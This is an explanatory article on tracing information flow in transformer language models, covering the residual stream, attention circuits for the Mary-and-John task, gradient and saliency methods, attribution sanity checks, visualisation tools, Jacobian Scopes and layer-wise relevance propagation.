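# Information flow analysis in transformer language models: tracing how input tokens shape internal representations and outputs

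## How a transformer moves information between tokens

Information flow analysis studies which parts of a language model's input influenced its internal state and output, and by what route. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes, but there are billions of these numbers and none are labeled. Researchers therefore compute attributions, which are scores for how much a word of the input, or an internal part of the model, mattered for some chosen quantity. They use these scores to try to find out where a wrong answer came from, or why a chat assistant refused one request and answered a similar one.

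A standard worked example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used sentences like this to study the internal workings of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. GPT-2 small is much smaller than the models people use now, but researchers still test methods on this task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because they can check their results against the earlier work.

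### Tokens and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The example sentence splits into 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. Rarer names can split into several tokens, so experimenters use names that are a single token.

The model looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets back a vector, a list of numbers that stands for that token. In small models the list has hundreds of entries, in large ones up to tens of thousands. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sentence. From then on the model keeps one vector per position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues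 (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its feed-forward block. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which comes up again below.) The final vector is thus the original embedding plus everything the layers added on the way. Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly that.

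### Attention heads

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, 144 in all. Their combined output at position $i$ is

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\; x_j^{\ell-1}\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads of the layer, and $j$ runs over position $i$ and all earlier positions. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}^{h}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly head $h$ at position $i$ reads from position $j$. The value and output matrices, $W_V^{h}$ and $W_O^{h}$, are fixed after training and turn the vector at position $j$ into what the head writes.

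The weights come from two further matrices. One turns the vector at position $i$ into a query, the other turns each vector at position $j$ into a key, and a position gets a high weight when its key matches the query. The softmax function then makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. The query and key matrices therefore determine which positions a head reads from, independently of the value and output matrices, which determine what it writes. A token can affect the answer through either mechanism.

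Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, as Geva and colleagues note. Feed-forward blocks and all other parts process each position separately. An early token can therefore influence the answer only through at least one attention head, and often does so through a chain of them. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. At best, it learns which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The Mary and John sentence ends in "to", so this model would have no basis for favouring "Mary".

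Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does it and arrived at 26 heads that carry out most of the task. In outline:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads read from the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) read that signal from the second "John" and write it into the stream at "to".
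3. The signal enters the queries of the name-mover heads, also at "to", and turns them away from John. They put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copy her name to the output.

Information from "Mary" reaches the answer in one hop, while information from the first "John" passes through a chain of three heads. This chain mostly carries a pointer to a position and, to a lesser degree, the name itself.

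There are too many possible chains to list. In each of the 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives $13^{12}$ sequences, about 23 trillion, before counting the different token positions a path can pass through.

### Feed-forward blocks and logits

The feed-forward block, or MLP, multiplies the vector at its position by a learned matrix, passes each resulting number (a neuron) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce $m_i^{\ell}$. It does not move information between positions, but it changes the information that later attention heads can move. Geva and colleagues traced the phrase "Iron Man" through a larger GPT-2 and found that the vector at its last token came to point toward words such as "Marvel" and "Stark", which are not in the prompt. In general, the early feed-forward blocks supplied most of this added information.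 A head in a late layer may therefore move much more information from a position than the identity of its token.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability library, reports figures for a prompt almost identical to the example, with the two names in the opposite order at the start and a bottle of milk in place of the drink. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and "John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. When two logits differ by 2.74, the token with the higher logit is about 15 times as probable as the other, whatever the remaining logits are.

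Because the final vector is a sum, the logit for "Mary" is also a sum, with one term for each head and feed-forward block. However, a normalisation step rescales the vector by its own length before each part of the model uses it, so the split into terms is exact only if the analyst holds that scale fixed.

### Newer designs

GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2, on which much of this research rests, all have a single residual stream. Some recent large models do not. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel streams and the update

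$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

where $X_\ell$ stacks the streams at one position, $F_\ell$ is the layer, $A_\ell$ blends the streams into the layer's input, $C_\ell$ distributes its output among them, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with one another. The plain sum has become a sum that each layer reshuffles, with mixing weights that depend on the input. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another variant, attention residuals, in which each layer takes a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs and computes the weights afresh for every token. Most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026).

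Attention has also changed. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, use what its designers call delta attention. These layers fold earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory instead of computing a separate weight for each one. The other 24 layers read from at most 2,048 selected positions at a time. Information from an early token still has to pass through a layer that mixes positions to reach a later one, but most layers of such a model have no ready-made table of attention weights to examine.

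### Three meanings of influence

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) represents a transformer as a graph, with the vectors at each position and layer as nodes and the operations that connect them as edges. The graph shows where information can go. How much went along a given edge is harder to say, because people use "flow" for three different quantities.

Sensitivity, which a gradient measures, is how much the output changes when the token's vector changes very slightly. Contribution is how much of some later vector came from the token, and can be found by splitting a sum into its terms. Removal is how the output would change without the token or a route from it, and measuring it requires running the model again with that token or route removed.

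A toy example with single numbers shows how the three can differ. Suppose token P adds 6 to the stream at the last position and token Q adds 2, for a sum of 8. A feed-forward neuron then subtracts whatever exceeds 4, so the output is 4.

| Token | Sensitivity (change in output per small change in the token) | Contribution (share of the sum) | Removal (drop in output without the token) |
|---|---|---|---|
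| P | 0 | 75% | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 25% | 0 |

Neither token matters when measured by sensitivity, because a small change to either leaves the sum above 4. P matters three times as much as Q when measured by contribution. Removing P halves the output, while removing Q leaves it unchanged. These removal effects don't add up, since removing both tokens lowers the output by 4, while the separate effects total 2.

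Similarly, in GPT-2 small, the name-mover heads contribute strongly to the logit for "Mary", but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all of them at once, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. An analyst who treats the attention weights as fixed and divides the heads' output among the tokens will trace the push toward "Mary" mainly to the token "Mary". But the second "John" also matters, since replacing it with "Bob" leaves the sentence without a single right answer. The second "John" acts through the queries, which help determine which tokens the heads attend to, so dividing up the heads' output will mostly miss its influence.

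None of these quantities is Shannon information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, averaged over many cases. Flow analysis usually concerns a single run on one prompt, in which every internal number is already determined. The two can also disagree, because a model's internal vectors can contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers often train a small classifier, or probe, to recover some property of the input from these vectors. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a successful probe shows that the information is present but gives no evidence that the model uses it.

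### Targets and baselines

Every attribution needs an attribution target, the quantity it is meant to explain. "Why did the model answer Mary?" is too loose, because the probability of "Mary" depends both on whether a person's name comes next and, separately, on which name it is. In the TransformerLens run, for example, the second most likely token was "the". Subtracting John's logit from Mary's cancels most of what the two names share and leaves the choice between them. The difference also has an absolute meaning that a single logit lacks, because adding the same constant to every logit changes each logit but not the difference or the probabilities.

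The choice of target affects performance figures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is 79.7%, far below 99.3%, probably because the lower figure requires the right name to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, while the higher figure only requires it to score higher than the other name. A target can also be something inside the model, such as the strength of a learned feature or how far a vector points along a direction associated with refusing.

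Many attributions also need a baseline, a reference value to measure against, because removing a token means putting something in its place. The table for the toy case used zero as the baseline. If P typically writes 5 on other prompts and the analyst substitutes that instead, the sum is 7, the output stays at 4, and P appears not to matter. Wang and colleagues rejected zero as arbitrary, since later parts of the model may rely on a component's usual output. They substituted averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the information that a name belongs in a given place but erase which name it was.

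A baseline can look sensible and still hide the attention heads that matter for a task. Ferrando and Voita studied a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about something that lasted from one year to a later year of the same century. Earlier work had used prompts with start years ending in 01 as the baseline. The heads that matter for the original task mattered just as much in those prompts, because the model still has to find a number above 01. They mattered less when the start year ended in 00, so comparing the original prompts with that baseline revealed them.

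### The chat template

A chat assistant uses the same mechanisms. With or without chat training, a model continues a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*. Software therefore formats a conversation with a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and whose it is. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the roles for Llama 3 models as system (standing instructions), user and assistant. Meta lists a fourth role, "ipython", for Llama 3.1.

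A Llama 3 prompt ends with the user's last message followed by a header that opens the assistant's turn. The model therefore computes the first token of its reply at a token in this header, not at a word the user wrote. The header is the same whether the user asks for a recipe or a weapon, so if one reply begins with help and the other with an apology, attention heads must have moved information about the request from the user's words to that token.

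## What was taken from saliency maps and visualisation of image models

Many attribution methods for language models come from work on image classifiers between 2013 and 2018. Most of these classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. Each classifier had a fixed list of classes, such as "labrador retriever", and gave each class one score. Class scores correspond to a language model's logits, and pixels to its input tokens.

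### Gradients of a class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would provide the ranking. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum, but near any particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

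Here $S_c(I)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $I$, and $w$ is its gradient, with one number for each pixel and colour channel. At each pixel, the saliency map shows the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces the whole map in one backward pass.

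The network had learned only from class labels, yet the maps showed roughly where the object was. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, which used location labels in training, had an error rate of 29.9%.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Their method measures the effect of removing part of the input, rather than the output's sensitivity to small changes in it.

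Gradient maps are often noisy, and two later methods produced cleaner ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formulas for both. SmoothGrad adds random noise $g_n$ to the image $N$ times and averages the resulting maps $E$:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E(x + g_n)$$

Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer holds a stack of grids $A^k$, each of which records how strongly one learned detector responds at each place in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ places in a grid to get a weight for that detector, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

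$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result marks regions, not individual pixels.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

An input can account for the whole change in a model's output and still have a gradient of zero, a problem called saturation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this with a one-variable function equivalent to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of $x = 2$, the function rises from 0 to 1, so the input accounts for a change of 1. But the function is flat above 1, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input. SmoothGrad doesn't help unless its noise is large enough to move the input below 1, where the function slopes.

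Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The attribution to input number $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output to explain and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 while $2\alpha$ is below 1, which is the first half of the line, and 0 after that. So

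$$\text{IG} = (2 - 0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

which is the true change. With several inputs, the attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For the toy tokens P and Q, which write 6 and 2 into a sum capped at 4, Integrated Gradients gives 3 to P and 1 to Q. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5%, and they advise users to check that the attributions add up.

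Sundararajan et al. (2017) also used axioms to argue for Integrated Gradients. One axiom requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they compute it. They presented a proof that Integrated Gradients is the only method that accumulates gradients along a single path and always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four new sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients within a class of attribution methods.

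Axioms don't settle every case, though. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change in output to the input that reached 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the starting values to the final ones. The Shapley method, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

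The attributions also depend on the baseline. For images the usual baseline is all black, and because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel gets zero attribution even if it belongs to a black object that the classifier recognised.

### Sanity checks

By 2018 there were many saliency methods, and people often chose between them by whether the maps looked right. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down to the input, and compared each new map with the original. The networks included Inception v3, a large image classifier, and small models for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

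| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM | Map changes substantially |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline of the object stays visible, but positive and negative values get scrambled |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Map hardly changes |

Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods failed, and their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no trained model.

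Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. For one such network, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten zero.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results in the randomisation test because both multiply by the input. Even if the gradient is random noise, the product is a noisy copy of the picture, and a viewer can still recognise what it shows. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored signs, the pixel rankings before and after randomisation remained similar, but with signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The values therefore did depend on the model, but a picture of their absolute sizes hid this. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of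 the tested methods as passing fully and notes that the metrics and the visual impression disagreed for some methods.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A map of random numbers computed from the weights would pass it. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image transformer, whose maps changed a great deal under randomisation.

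Deletion tests remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the class score falls. They are more demanding, but their results depend on how the pixels are removed. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) compared classifiers of semiconductor wafers. When they set pixels to zero, maps built from a transformer's attention weights did better than Grad-CAM maps of three other networks. When they blurred the pixels, the order reversed.

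### What a unit responds to

Saliency maps show which part of an input mattered, but not what the network detected there. To learn that, researchers needed a way to describe the network's internal units. Simonyan and colleagues had already made a picture for each class by starting from a blank image and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the class score. They used the raw score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. This is also a reason to choose logits as attribution targets.

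*Feature Visualization* (2017) applied the same optimisation procedure to units inside GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The alternative is to search a dataset for the images that excite a unit most. Optimisation can separate what drives the unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it, but it shows only an extreme case, and without constraints it produces noise that the unit responds to. The two approaches are useful together. An optimised picture for one neuron suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. More varied optimised pictures, along with dataset examples that included a spoon with a fur-like texture, showed that it mostly responded to fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. Cases like this suggested that single neurons might be the wrong units to analyse, and features in language models are meant to solve this problem.

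Olah and colleagues combined visualisation with attribution in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They objected that a single pixel means little, and that a saliency map covers one class at a time and leaves out the hidden layers. So they computed each hidden unit's attribution as its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and labelled the unit with a picture of what it detects. A user could then see that a floppy-ear detector had raised the classifier's score for "labrador retriever", and trace the detector back to units in earlier layers.

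There were tens of thousands of neurons, too many to show separately. Summing attributions by position hides which detectors were responsible, while a total for each detector doesn't show where it responded. Olah and colleagues therefore grouped neurons that were active together, but the groups had to be recomputed for each image.

### Diagrams of language models

Researchers can label a language model's internal vectors with words instead of pictures. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final vector. It multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens that score highest.

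Katz and Belinkov (2023) used these labels in *VISIT* to draw a model's computation as a graph. Each node is a vector or a small group of neurons, labelled with its top token. Its colour shows how highly it ranks the model's final prediction, and the width of an edge shows an attention score or the strength of an activation. They ran GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentence. In layer 10, the graph marks in red a head that gives "Mary" the lowest possible rank. Wang and colleagues had already found by experiment that this head makes the model less likely to predict "Mary". A component's label can also differ from the prediction it feeds into. The attention output of layer 10 has "John" as its top token and gives "Mary" about 2%, but the sum of that output and the residual stream gives "Mary" almost 93%.

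Katz and Belinkov drew only the strongest activations to keep the graph readable. They acknowledge that this could mislead, since weakly active neurons may also matter, and that they did not intervene on the model to check the graph.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) selects connections by contribution instead, using Ferrando and Voita's flow-routes algorithm. It displays a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, and shows only the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold the user sets. Clicking on a connection brings up the attention head most responsible for it, with one map of the head's attention weights and another of its contributions. The weights always sum to one, even if the head wrote almost nothing, while the contributions sum to the head's importance at that step. Clicking on a feed-forward block lists the neurons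 that contributed most. In one example, a small model completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732, and the tool shows a late feed-forward block promoting numbers above 32.

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, offer two views. One is a grid of the tokens decoded at every layer and position, shaded by probability. The other is a Sankey diagram, in which bands of varying width run from the input at the bottom to the prediction at the top. The tool computes the widths from the top down. Where an attention output $a$ joins the residual vector $x$, attention gets the share

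$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert + \lVert x\rVert}$$

of the flow, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector, and the residual stream gets the rest. The tool then divides attention's share among earlier positions according to the average attention weights of the heads. Length says nothing about direction, so by default a component that pushes against the prediction gets as wide a band as an equally long one that supports it.

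Brunello and colleagues used the tool to study an error by a version of Mistral 7B, which reversed 13843234 as 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the position where the model wrongly wrote "3", the grid showed an "8" in the output of a feed-forward block near the top of the network. They suggest that the model had computed the right digit and then lost it. The Sankey diagram offers little support for this, as it gives that block 1.7% of the flow and the others in the layer at least 1.8%. When they inserted the vector for "8" by hand, the model put the two digits in the right order but added an extra 3 at the end. This shows that the internal state at that point affects the digit, but not that the feed-forward block's "8" was the missing information.

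### HeadVis and heads with several jobs

These three tools show many components processing one prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) shows a single attention head processing many texts, much as dataset examples do for a neuron in an image model. Heads are harder to display than neurons because a head links pairs of positions and can write in many directions, whereas a neuron has one activation at a time and writes in one direction.

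A HeadVis user picks an attention head from a scatter plot and sees the passages where it attends most strongly, with each token coloured by its highest attention weight. Another plot compresses the head's queries, keys and outputs to a few dimensions, where separate behaviours may appear as separate clusters. The tool can also break one attention link down into the pairs of learned features that produced it. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

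Luger and colleagues examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that had looked simple in earlier, narrower studies. One was known for measuring the width of a line of text by attending from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The three behaviours form separate clusters. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that none of the displays had revealed.

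Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples contained a multiple-choice question. It seems to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text by finding and copying whatever the model has marked as relevant. The researchers' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, though they are not fully convinced.

For a third head, they wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and saying that all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The word itself did not show why, because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. Replacing "Ivory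 Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

These are a few case studies from one model, and the line-width head was an unusually clean case. Luger and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from their own and earlier work, that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its general behaviour. It is therefore safest to use a label such as "name-mover" only to describe what a head does on sentences like those in the experiment.

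### What does not carry over

Pixel values can change by small amounts, but tokens are discrete, so gradient methods for text work on the embedding vector. The analyst must then reduce that vector's hundreds or thousands of numbers to one score per token. Integrated Gradients follows a line through vectors that match no token. Its usual starting point for text, a vector of zeros, is not a valid input either, whereas a black image is. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that unimportant words tend to get short vectors in training. Visualisation by optimisation has the same problem, because the vector that activates a unit most may not correspond to any word.

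Order also matters more in text. Deleting a token moves all later tokens forward by one position, so it changes more than the deleted word, whereas covering a patch of an image leaves every other pixel in place. Grad-CAM's coarse regions are still informative because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring tokens can have unrelated roles. Even identical tokens can have different roles, as the two occurrences of "John" do.

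Finally, a language model makes a new prediction at every step, whereas an image classifier makes one decision per image. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a translation system, they computed separate attributions for every output token and found, for example, that "und" depended mostly on "and". The LM Transparency Tool also draws a different graph for each position. Each prediction is a distribution over the whole vocabulary, and Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jacobian Scopes* that a single class score does not capture this. The model's output also becomes part of its input, so the tenth token of a reply can depend on the nine before it as well as on the prompt.

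## Tracing an output back to input tokens with gradients and relevance scores

Removing tokens one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each token, and a prompt can have thousands. Gradient methods score all of them with one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass starts at the attribution target, such as the logit for "Mary", and works back through the layers to the embeddings. For each token $t$, it produces a gradient $g_t$ the same size as the token's embedding $x_t$. Each number in $g_t$ shows how the target would respond to a small change in the corresponding number in $x_t$.

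The analyst then has to reduce $g_t$ to a single score. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe two common choices:

$$\text{gradient times input: } R_t = g_t \cdot x_t, \qquad \text{gradient norm: } R_t = \lVert g_t \rVert$$

Gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's embedding by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the products. The sum estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. A positive score means the token raised the target, and a negative score means it lowered it. The norm is the gradient's length, which is never negative. It measures how much a small change to the embedding in the most effective direction could move the target. The two scores can disagree. A token with embedding (2, 1) and gradient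 (3, −6) has a gradient-times-input score of 6 − 6 = 0 but a norm of about 6.7.

Both scores suffer from saturation, so each is zero for the toy tokens P and Q. According to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), gradient times input is also noisy in deep models because the gradient can change erratically between nearly identical inputs.

### Jacobian Scopes

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced Jacobian Scopes, a family of gradient norms that differ in their target. Let $y$ be the vector at the last position after the final normalisation, from which the model computes its logits. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ is a table of how every number in $y$ responds to every number in the embedding of token $t$. Computing all of it would take one backward pass for each number in $y$, often thousands. The analyst instead picks one direction $v$ and computes

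$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert_2$$

This is the norm of the gradient of $v \cdot y$, so one backward pass gives the influence of every token. For small changes in the embedding, the norm is the furthest that $y$ could move along $v$ per unit of change.

Semantic Scope sets $v$ to the unembedding vector of a target word, so $v \cdot y$ is that word's logit and the influence is an ordinary gradient norm.

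Fisher Scope sets $v$ to the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole probability distribution most. Finding it takes some care. The usual measure of change between two distributions, the KL divergence, is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so its gradient at the starting point is always zero. Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature, which has a simple formula:

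$$F = W^{\mathsf T}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\mathsf T}\big)W$$

Here $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities, $W$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token, and $v$ is the leading eigenvector of $F$. Since $F$ depends only on $W$ and $p$, computing $v$ requires no further pass through the network.

Temperature Scope sets $v$ to $y$ divided by its length. The logits grow in proportion to the length of $y$, and larger logits make the distribution sharper. This version therefore finds the tokens that control the model's confidence.

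Liu and colleagues applied Semantic Scope to a small Llama 3.2 model as it completed a description of a person. They traced the prediction "liberal" mainly to the token "Columbia", and "conservative" to "the South". They present this as a sign of possible political bias. But this is a single example, and because the score is a norm, it can't show whether "Columbia" raised or lowered the logit for "liberal".

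Fisher Scope is better suited to translation, where several next words may be acceptable. In a passage from Dante's *Inferno*, the model translated "mondo" as "world" with high probability, and the influence came mostly from that Italian word. For a phrase that means "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind", the model spread its probability over several possible wordings, and the influence came from several source words. Semantic Scope would have explained only one of those wordings, chosen arbitrarily.

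To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on passages whose last word depends on distant context and on German-to-English translation. The best Scope significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better in the other, translation with Gemma-3 4B.

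The margins were mostly small. On the first dataset, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a combined score (more negative is better) of −1.86 with Temperature Scope, −1.72 with gradient times input and −0.35 with randomly chosen tokens. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best Scope scored −1.32 and gradient times input −1.28. Semantic Scope beat gradient times input in six combinations and lost in the other six, so the norm and the product ranked tokens about equally well.

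Fisher and Temperature Scopes did surprisingly well, given that neither uses the correct token and the test measures only that token's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the input tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A gradient describes how a logit would change, but an analyst may want to divide up the logit itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, does this. Researchers developed it for image classifiers in 2015 and later adapted it to transformers. It starts with an amount of relevance equal to the logit and passes it back one layer at a time, with each unit dividing what it receives among its inputs. The total should stay the same at every layer:

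$$\sum_t R_t^{\ell} = \text{logit} \quad \text{for every layer } \ell$$

where $R_t^{\ell}$ is the relevance at token position $t$ and layer $\ell$. This is the conservation rule. For a linear layer, in which unit $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

(In practice, a small number added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose a unit receives inputs of 2 and −1 with weights of 3 and 2. Its value is 6 − 2 = 4, so if 4 units of relevance arrive from the layer above, it passes back 6 to the first input and −2 to the second.

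In a network made only of such layers, LRP gives the same answer as gradient times input. The two methods differ at a transformer's nonlinear operations, because gradient times input no longer conserves the total there. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules that LRP uses for these operations instead.

| Operation | Problem for gradient times input | LRP rule |
|---|---|---|
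| Normalisation | Doubling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged, so the inputs' scores sum to roughly zero | Treat the scale as a constant |
| Activation function (GELU, SiLU) | The output is not proportional to the input | Write the output as the input times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant |
| Gated unit | For a product $ab$, each factor gets a score of $ab$, so the total doubles | Give each factor half |
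| Attention | The attention weights and the vectors they multiply both depend on the input | Treat the attention weights as constants |

Gated units, which multiply two vectors element by element, are common in the feed-forward blocks of recent models, including the Llama and Qwen families. Most of these LRP rules can be implemented by treating certain quantities as constants in the backward pass, so LRP takes about as much compute as gradient times input.

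Conservation is rarely exact. Many layers add a fixed number, called a bias, to their output, and Achtibat and colleagues explain that the bias absorbs some of the relevance, which then never reaches the input. Arras and colleagues note that the token scores sum to the logit only when all biases are zero, which gives programmers a way to check their code. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions for transformers also lost any relevance that belonged to a token's position, because they ignored the encoding of positions.

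### AttnLRP and RelP

Treating attention weights as constants assigns all the relevance to the vectors that the heads copied and none to the queries and keys that determined where the heads attended. In the Mary and John sentence, the second "John" therefore receives no relevance for its effect on where the name-mover heads attend.

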